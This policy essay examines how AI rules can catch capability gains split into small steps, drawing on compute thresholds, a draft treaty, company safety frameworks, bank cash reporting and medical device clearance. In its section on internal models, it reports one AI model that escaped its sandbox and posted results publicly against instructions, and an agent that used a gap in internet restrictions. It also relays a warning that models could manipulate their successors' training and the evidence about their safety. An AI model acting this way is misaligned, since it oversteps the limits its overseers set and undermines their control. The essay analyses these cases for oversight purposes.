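Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the easiest place to start because they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, in order to bill them. Ansari rates the use of these records as possible today, and describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total approaches a legal threshold. Providers would also check who each customer is, much as banks do, but would not have to look at the customer's code or data.

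This works well when one customer rents everything from one provider. It does not cover chips that people own, and no provider can count the computing its customers do elsewhere. Just after California's SB 1047 failed, Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that customer checks based on a compute threshold have the same weakness as the threshold itself. Kryś and colleagues conclude that cloud companies would need to share information. A central office could combine their reports, but it would then hold a detailed record of which organisations do large amounts of computing, including many with no connection to AI.

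Registers of clusters and chips would cover privately owned hardware. A cluster register lists sites above a certain capacity, while a chip register follows individual chips from the factory to each owner. Tracking new chips is fairly feasible because only a few factories make the advanced ones, but chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Neither register shows what the owner is training, so officials would still have to ask or inspect. Chips that counted their own operations could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

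People who take part in a training run can also report it. Whistleblower protection is useful because an employee may know that several sites are working on one model when no outside record connects them. It would do less for volunteers, who have no job to protect and may be identified only by an online nickname, as some of INTELLECT-1's contributors are in its acknowledgements. Participants may also not know that the law requires anyone to report the run, so a reporting channel needs clear public rules about which projects qualify.

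### A treaty with a limit of sixteen chips

The most detailed attempt to combine these measures is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China, so its limits are far lower than those in existing laws.

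| Training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and move any that weren't already in a declared facility into one. They would give the treaty's technical body a list of the chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any of these chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Whistleblowers would have legal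 protection and a confidential channel to the technical body.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly by calculating how long a prohibited run would take:

time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner whose chips fall just below the registration level could therefore do a small run that should have been reported, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

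That calculation fails if many small clusters work together, so the treaty has an aggregation rule for hardware. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Under the last test, INTELLECT-1's 112 chips would have been a single cluster at seven times the limit, even though they were on different continents.

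The treaty would have allowed both public runs, subject to approval, since each used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But the approval process is designed for a conventional data centre. American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present at "the training facility" and agree in writing before training starts, which would be awkward for a run with 30 contributors and impossible for one that strangers can join at any time. The treaty also restricts research that would make compliance harder to verify, which probably includes work on better ways to train across many sites.

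The treaty is less thorough about discreteness. It adds up chips that work together, but its training limits apply to each run. Its articles on definitions and training do not add up successive runs on the same model by unconnected developers. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP on each round of further training is strict by current standards, but several developers modifying a model in turn could together exceed that limit while each stayed under it.

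### The cost of a lower registration level

The US Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have required reports on clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The treaty's threshold of sixteen H100s, which can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, is more than 6,000 times lower. Clusters this small would be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

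They defend the level of 16 by arguing that few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. That level protects hobbyists, but not universities, hospitals or small companies. Ball wrote in 2024 that most universities had at best a few hundred AI chips, shared among all their researchers. Many of these chips would have to go into declared facilities.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the level might have to fall to eight. Barnett accepts that a lower level would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Each reduction covers more owners who are doing nothing dangerous, and these owners are increasingly likely to be individuals, so officials would eventually need to know what people keep in their homes. Such a rule would also sacrifice benefits that Kryś and colleagues see in decentralised training, including a check on the power of the largest companies and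 ways to learn from private data without collecting it in one place.

Lowering the registration level once would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so the level would have to fall at the same rate to give the same assurance. Starting from 16 chips, it would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. This is their main reason for restricting AI research as well as hardware. They say it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be wrong even if they could.

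A government that wants to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP may have to accept some of this intrusion. One that only wants developers to test models above 10²⁵ does not need to cover clusters as small as 16 chips, which would take about 20 years to reach that total on their own. It could register large clusters, require cloud companies to report customers whose combined use is high, and require whoever organises a joint run to report it. This would miss a group that deliberately hid, but it would have covered Prime Intellect and Covenant AI had their runs been large enough, without requiring every university laboratory to declare its computers.

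## Company safety frameworks that require new tests after accumulated changes

Governments may struggle to find a training run spread across many small sites, but an AI company has records of all its own runs. Some companies have used this advantage to write rules for gradual change, promising to test a model again for dangerous abilities once enough improvements have built up since the last test. In their early safety policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each gave a number for how much improvement would require a new test.

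### Anthropic's two conditions

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Under it, staff would routinely run a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be comprehensively assessed. A model met this description if its effective compute, which measures performance rather than computation, had risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment in other cases.

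In a comprehensive assessment, testers would work out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, then check whether the model had the necessary abilities. They would test a version without safety training, because a safety-trained model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and would allow for the tools, prompts and fine-tuning available to a realistic attacker. They would aim to finish within about a month. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a dangerous level, Anthropic would treat it as having reached that level and strengthen its safeguards.

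The six-month condition covers improvements that compute thresholds miss, such as better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task). Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of these improvements.

Elapsed time is a rough substitute for measuring accumulated changes, because improvements after pre-training don't arrive evenly. In a footnote, Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a threefold rise in effective compute each year, or about 1.7-fold in six months. But DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3, so a six-month testing interval that started with V3 would still have had five months left.

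The policy also had no rule for combining the two conditions. Suppose a new model has 3.9 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, and almost six months of other improvements multiply that gain by another 1.7. The total gain is about 6.6-fold, yet neither condition requires a new assessment.

### Intervals and safety margins

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a target of testing models after every sixfold gain in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The shortest interval was in OpenAI's draft policy of December 2023, which called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

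| Policy | Gain in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | Fourfold | 3 months |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Fourfold | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 | Sixfold | 3 months |

The interval between tests determines how cautious they have to be. If a model can improve sixfold before anyone tests it again, the tests have to trigger a warning while the model is still at least sixfold short of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind planned its tests this way. Anthropic's first policy combined a sixfold margin with tests after every fourfold improvement, which left some room for error. The second version replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts by testers, because the company thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

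Anthropic also said it had moved from three months to six because the shorter interval forced teams to concentrate on testing often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This is plausible, since a month-long assessment every three months would take up a third of the year.

*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the second version of the policy weaker. Anthropic had originally promised tests after every fourfold gain, even in the middle of a training run, but now promised only to check "routinely". In a reply to the same criticism in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's staff said they did not understand the objection. The wording matters because nobody knows that a model has made a fourfold gain until someone runs the check. A policy that fixes the amount of change should therefore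 also fix how often staff check for it.

### How to measure effective compute

Effective compute is an estimate based on test results, not a count of operations. A company can train a series of models by a fixed method, using more compute each time, and plot how performance improves. It then tests a new model and reads off how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. If B(C) is the performance of a baseline model trained with compute C, the gain in effective compute is the number K for which

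performance of the new model = B(K × C)

A model trained with the same number of operations (FLOP) as its predecessor can have twice the effective compute if its developer found a better way to train it. Anthropic estimated that leading models improved about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying a 4.2-fold gain from more training compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after pre-training. An official who counted only FLOP would have recorded only the 4.2-fold gain from training compute.

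However, small errors in testing cause much larger errors in K. On Pistillo and Villalobos's assumption that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, a fourfold gain lowers a model's loss by only about 19%. If the tests overstated the new model's loss by 2%, a true gain of 4.5-fold would look like 3.9-fold, and the company would wrongly conclude that no assessment was due.

The result also depends on which tests the company uses. Anthropic planned to combine scores from areas such as coding and science. If a model gains tenfold in coding and nothing in science, the overall gain with equal weights on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about 3.2-fold. The model might have become much better at breaking into computers without needing a new assessment.

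Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might switch to another metric. For a regulator, checking the figure is the greater difficulty. An inspector can roughly verify a company's FLOP from its chip records, but would need the company's baseline models, tests and choice of weights to verify K.

### Five small updates

Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then updates it five times, with each update multiplying its effective compute by 1.35. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimates, each update equals about a month of average progress.

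| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Second | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| Third | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| Fourth | 1.35 | 3.32 |
| Fifth | 1.35 | 4.48 |

Anthropic's second policy requires a new assessment after the fifth update, because five increases of 35% multiply the starting level by about 4.5. OpenAI's twofold interval would have required tests after the third update. Google DeepMind's sixfold interval would have allowed a sixth update, though its three-month limit on fine-tuning might well have applied first.

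If the rule compared each version only with the one before it, the gain would be a factor of 1.35 every time and no assessment would ever be due. After twelve updates, the model would have about 37 times the effective compute of the last version the company assessed. The EU's one-third rule has the same weakness if "the original model" means the latest version. A single company can fix this with little extra work, because it already has the earlier results and only has to compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed.

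### From fixed intervals to periodic reports

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the July version no longer includes the fourfold and six-month conditions. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some of its internal ones, as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

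A periodic report does not depend on measuring change. If the five updated models were public, the next report would have to cover those still in use, however small the company judged each update to be. But a lot can change between reports. At a growth rate of 35-fold a year, effective compute rises almost sixfold in six months and about eightfold in seven. Just before a new report is due, the last one may describe models as they were seven months earlier.

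Under a separate rule for large changes between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not give a number for "significantly". The comparison also includes models covered only by a system card, the document on tests and risks that accompanies a release. If each of the five updates came with such a card, each could become the baseline for the next, and perhaps none would count as significantly more capable. The public would learn something about each update from the cards, but this rule would not require a deeper analysis of all five together.

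The company rewrote the policy mainly because of competition, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while less careful ones continued. It had also come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, and a slower schedule makes that easier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental principle and said the change broke promises many people had relied on.

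Google DeepMind has added an earlier trigger based on ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, explains that the company now assesses a model at "tracked capability levels", before it reaches the more dangerous critical levels. Like any trigger based on ability, this one applies regardless of the number of updates, but it depends on somebody running the tests. The company's own summary, *Frontier Safety*, promises detection "throughout the model lifecycle", which leaves the timing open.

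OpenAI relies more on stages. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its policy, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These are sensible points for a review, because the model gains access to more people and systems. But five updates to a model that employees already use would not trigger either review, so OpenAI would have to catch their combined effect through monitoring or extra tests.

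### Models in internal use

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release, but this commitment doesn't cover models that only employees use. Such models can still do harm. Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could have opportunities to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

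OpenAI had a less extreme version of this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the model behaved when a limited group of employees used it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It once got out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only to the company's internal messaging service.

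OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and then restored limited access. A test triggered by public release would have come too late. Monthly retesting with the old tests might not have helped either, because they were designed for shorter tasks. Safety frameworks therefore need rules for updating tests as well as for when to run them.

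OpenAI also found a small-scale version of the discreteness problem in its monitoring. Its older controls checked one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The new monitor checks the whole sequence and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own system, and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour.

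Anthropic's current policy requires reporting on some internal models as well as on public releases. Its Risk Reports must cover, at a minimum, any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. A slow internal assessment therefore delays the public analysis.

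### Safety cases during training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can be deadly. A safety case for training would require a company to explain why a run is safe to continue, instead of waiting to assess the finished model.

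OpenAI proposed a move in this direction on 29 September 2026, in guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also recommended monitoring that could automatically pause a training run, and records that an AI agent could not alter, but the guidelines did not cover internal or public deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

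A change can require a new safety case even if it has no measurable size. Suppose a company argues that a model cannot attack outside computers during training because it has no internet access. Giving the model access would not increase its training compute or effective compute, but it would invalidate the argument, and the company would have to make a new one before continuing. The same would apply to new tools, longer memory or permission to work with other agents.

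But the company has to notice that an assumption has failed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes a report that one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Nobody had decided to give the agent access, so there was no planned change to trigger a review. Zvi thought the safety-case plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, though perhaps still not enough.

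### What a legal duty would add

All of these rules depend on companies testing their own models well. In the exchange about Anthropic's second policy, the staff member conceded significant "under-elicitation", meaning that testers had not brought out everything the models could do. The staff member argued that the models were so far below the dangerous levels that better testing would not have changed the conclusion. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it gets weaker as models improve.

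A company can also rewrite its rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The new text can take effect on the day the company publishes it. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes added oversight, such as giving the trust the power to request external reviews, but Anthropic also used this process to remove the fourfold rule.

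California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but lets them write their own. A legislature could instead set the reporting dates and require each company to compare every model in use, including internal ones, with the last version it fully assessed. The company could not delay the report by deciding that each change was too small to matter, or drop the duty when it became inconvenient. Officials could demand the test results behind the report and penalise a company that misreported them.

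The duty would also apply to companies that have made no promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI safety non-profit METR, reports that twenty companies had joined a 2024 commitment to publish safety policies, but lists only twelve companies with one. A common duty would partly address Anthropic's concern about competition, since a careful company would no longer be the only one spending time on assessments. Companies outside the legislature's jurisdiction would still have an advantage.

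A report every three or six months would be too slow for a sudden jump in ability or a serious incident, so the law would need to require faster reporting of those. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* made a similar request, calling for SB 53 to require monitoring for potential serious incidents during the training and evaluation of frontier models. On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

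Periodic reports would still combine only one company's changes. If the five updates came from five unconnected developers, a regulator could discover the total 4.5-fold gain only by linking their reports or testing the final model.

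## Cash reporting and medical devices as older rules for small steps

American officials have faced a version of the discreteness problem with cash since the 1970s, because a person can deposit a large sum in many small amounts. Medical regulators have a related problem, because manufacturers can change a device gradually until it has little in common with the version that doctors first tried on patients.

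### How banks add up cash

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were increasingly using banks. Under the Treasury's regulations, a bank must file a currency transaction report if a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers too, but the Treasury required only the bank to file.

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. It added an aggregation rule in 1987 because people were splitting their transactions to stay below the threshold, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The current rule, in eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats several transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they come to more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits and withdrawals have separate totals.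 All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day.

The words "on behalf of" cover some groups as well as individuals. If three employees of a shop each deposit $4,000 of its takings at a different branch, the bank must report the $12,000 total, even though no employee exceeded the threshold. The bank can calculate this total because all the money goes into an account it holds.

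The rule does not add up deposits at different banks or on different days. Two other rules partly fill these gaps. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split up a transaction to avoid a report, which is called structuring. In 1992, it authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports, which banks must file on customers who appear to be structuring, even if no day's total exceeds $10,000.

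| Cash deposits | Must a bank add them up? | Is the customer structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day, for convenience | Yes, if it knows they are for the same person | No |
| $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day, to avoid a report | No | Yes |
| $6,000 on each of two days, for convenience | No | No |
| $6,000 on each of two days, to avoid a report | No | Yes |
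| $6,000 from each of two unconnected customers | No | No |

The result in the last row is sensible for cash, because two strangers' savings remain separate even if they use the same bank. It would be a poor result for AI, because when two unconnected developers train the same model in turn, their work combines. Adding up their training by model would be like adding up deposits by account.

A bank's computers record every deposit a customer makes, but nobody keeps a running total of the training done on a published model. Any developer can download a copy, change it and publish the result somewhere else. Cloud providers see only the computing that their own customers rent, and the voluntary ancestry records on Hugging Face usually omit the amount of training.

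Banks also know who their customers are. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, requires a report to name the document the bank used to check the customer's identity, such as a driving licence. Writing "known customer" is not enough. No institution makes this check on an anonymous volunteer who fine-tunes a model at home.

### Ratzlaf and the importance of intent

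The leading case on structuring is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but that it could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees, without a report.

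The casino lent Ratzlaf a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Since banks had to report large cash transactions too, he bought each cheque from a different bank and kept each one below $10,000. According to the dissenting opinion, he paid off $76,000 of his debt with cheques for $9,500 each, which would make eight cheques. No bank had to file a report, because each sold him only one cheque, for less than the threshold.

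Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to avoid the reports. He argued that he could not be guilty unless he knew that splitting them was illegal, since the criminal penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the law. The trial judge had told the jury that the government did not need to prove that he knew. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Ratzlaf, by five votes to four, and reversed the judgment upholding his conviction.

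Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might make two deposits of $9,500 a week instead of one larger deposit to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Others might split their deposits because they feared that a report would attract burglars, or wanted to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1862 law that imposed a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more. The court had later said that a person could legally avoid the duty by writing two cheques for $10.

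In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun replied that anyone who splits a transaction to prevent a report must already know that the law regulates cash, and so could hardly complain of having no warning. The dissenters also feared that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, though the majority thought juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from his conduct.

Congress sided with the dissenters within nine months. It removed the wilfulness requirement from the structuring offence, and since 23 September 1994 the government has had to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting rules, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*.

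Even this stricter law depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week commits a crime if she does it to prevent a report, but not if she does it because her safe is small. Prosecutors have to show why she did it, perhaps from messages or from what she said to the bank.

A similar ban for AI would cover a company that divided one training run among several contractors to stay below a compute threshold. It would not cover the three unconnected firms in the European example, because they had no evasive purpose. A legislature could remove the purpose requirement, as Congress removed the wilfulness requirement, but the ban would then punish developers for combinations they neither planned nor knew about.

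A ban on deliberate splitting would still be useful alongside an aggregation rule. For example, if a law added up all the training one company did on a model, the ban could deter that company from setting up a nominally independent firm to do the last part of the training.

### What cash reports achieve

Banks and other financial institutions filed more than 167 million currency transaction reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of these through the government's main database during that period. Some agencies also read reports on their own systems, but in 2023 agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the database and their own systems combined.

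Investigators search the whole collection of reports for a suspect's name, so a report that nobody has opened may still be useful. Ninety-one percent of agencies told GAO that the reports were important to their investigations or prosecutions. But about 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought that would have been about as efficient.

The best evidence for aggregation comes from the criminal investigation branch of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS (2026) found that in 66.8% of the investigations the branch opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a currency transaction report. In 89.1% of those investigations, at least one report combined several transactions, so about 60% of all new investigations involved a subject with a combined report.

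That does not show that the combined reports led to the investigations. Only 11.7% of the investigations began directly with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and that figure includes suspicious activity reports. The IRS also doesn't say what proportion of law-abiding business owners have combined reports, for comparison. That proportion may be high, because many restaurants and petrol stations handle a lot of cash.

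Banks find aggregation difficult even though they hold their customers' records. The rule requires them to total the transactions for each person who comes to the counter as well as for each account holder, and the person at the counter may not be a customer. One large bank told GAO that it collects this person's details for every transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones take the day's total above $10,000. Three other large banks do not collect these details for transactions below $10,000.

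Combining too many transactions can also make reports harder to use. One bank had seen reports that named more than 750 people or businesses, and some investigators complained that large reports mixed unrelated transactions. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it added together all the modified versions of Llama, because most of them are separate branches.

The $10,000 threshold has also become much stricter than it was probably meant to be. If the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. The Treasury could have changed the figure by regulation at any time in those fifty years. The European Commission has a similar power over the AI Act's threshold, but would have to use it to keep the threshold up to date.

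Raising the threshold would also deprive investigators of reports they use. The median cash deposits and withdrawals in the reports used in IRS investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543, so adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed most of those reports. Many of the reports investigators use are therefore close to the threshold, where banks also file many that nobody opens.

One way to reduce this conflict is to set different thresholds for different risks. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise its reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That month, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) renewed an order that lowers the threshold to $1,000 for currency exchanges, cheque cashers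 and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. The order is aimed at Mexican drug cartels and expires on 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

Executive Order 14110 used the same approach when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The cash order also expires within 180 days, so officials have to decide regularly whether the lower figure is still worthwhile. The general threshold stays at $10,000 unless they change it.

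Suspicious activity reports would be harder to copy. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarises the guidance on them that FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators issued in October 2025. A bank does not have to report a customer merely because a series of transactions is close to $10,000. It has to report only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something unlawful is happening. Fine-tuning a published model is normally legal, so a cloud provider that watched a customer do it ten times would have nothing unlawful to suspect. A legislature would have to describe the pattern it wanted providers to report, such as repeated large training runs that start from the same model.

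### Medical devices and their ancestors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers of the riskiest medical devices to prove that each device is safe and effective. Most medium-risk devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

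A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the manufacturer's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Manufacturers can often show this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial, which saves time and money when the change is small, such as a new handle on a familiar surgical tool.

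The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and that one by comparison with another. Small differences can add up to a large one, as with successive changes under the EU's one-third rule. If a part grew by 10% in each of ten successive devices, it would end up about 2.6 times its original size.

The ASR XL hip implant, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, is a well-known example. Its ball and socket were both metal, and wear between them could release particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation to replace it within five years.

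The FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant without requiring a clinical trial of it. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg used FDA clearance records to trace the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on. They found a family of 95 devices going back more than five decades.

This shows that a long chain can lead to a dangerous device, but the researchers chose a device they already knew had failed, so their study cannot show how often such chains cause harm. A safe implant might have just as many ancestors.

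Kadakia and colleagues (2023) looked at many more devices in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*. They began with 156 510(k)-cleared devices that were subject to Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

They also compared predicates that had a Class I recall with a matched group of other predicates. The recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a descendant with a Class I recall (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large difference.

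The study does not prove that descendants inherited their predicates' faults. Some types of device, such as ventilators, may be recalled more often because any failure can kill a patient, and matching may not fully remove such differences. A regulator can still use the result without proving inheritance. When a device fails, its descendants are an obvious place to look for the same fault, and a regulator can find many of those descendants through the FDA's records.

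A model's ancestry could be useful in the same way. If researchers found a hidden weakness in a base model, officials could warn the developers of its descendants. However, developers can usually publish a fine-tuned model without naming its parent, whereas device manufacturers have to name a predicate to get 510(k) clearance.

The FDA handles changes by a single manufacturer better than changes across generations. A manufacturer must apply for a new clearance if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance, the manufacturer should compare the changed device with the last version the agency cleared, so five small changes count together. But each new clearance creates a new starting point, and a competitor can then use that device as its predicate.

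### Approving changes in advance

This system is awkward for software, because a manufacturer may want to update a program many times a year. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA accepts both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

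The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

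Suppose a company sells a program that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could do this every month. If one version found only 88%, the company could not release it under the plan. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new intended use, so it would need a separate application.

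The plan controls small steps by limiting where they can lead. The number of updates matters little, because every version has to pass the same tests. However, the tests detect a decline only in what they measure. The program could improve overall while missing more strokes in children, and the company might not notice unless the test set included enough children's scans.

Congress also prevented these updates from creating a new chain of predicates. Another manufacturer can compare its device only with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with a version the first company later changed under its plan. The reviewed versions can still form a long chain.

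A plan of this kind would be harder to write for a general-purpose model. The stroke program has one intended use, so the manufacturer and the FDA can agree on what counts as better or worse. A language model can write poetry, give medical advice and search for weaknesses in computer systems. An update that improves its programming skills might be what customers want and also make it more dangerous.

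A plan for such a model could instead set upper limits on its scores in tests of dangerous abilities. The company could retrain the model and connect it to new tools as long as it stayed below those limits, but reaching one would require a new review. This resembles the companies' own safety frameworks, except that the regulator would have to approve the tests and limits, and the company could not quietly change them.

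The regulator would also need an approval it could withhold. The FDA can insist on a plan's terms because a manufacturer cannot legally sell most medium-risk devices without clearance. Hospitals also have reason to check that a device is cleared, because they buy devices openly and could face lawsuits over unapproved ones. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model, though the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market after its release.

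Even a licence would do little to control changes to a model that anyone can download. The original developer could follow its plan while other people made changes that the plan did not allow. If they gave the modified model away, the regulator would have no sales to stop.
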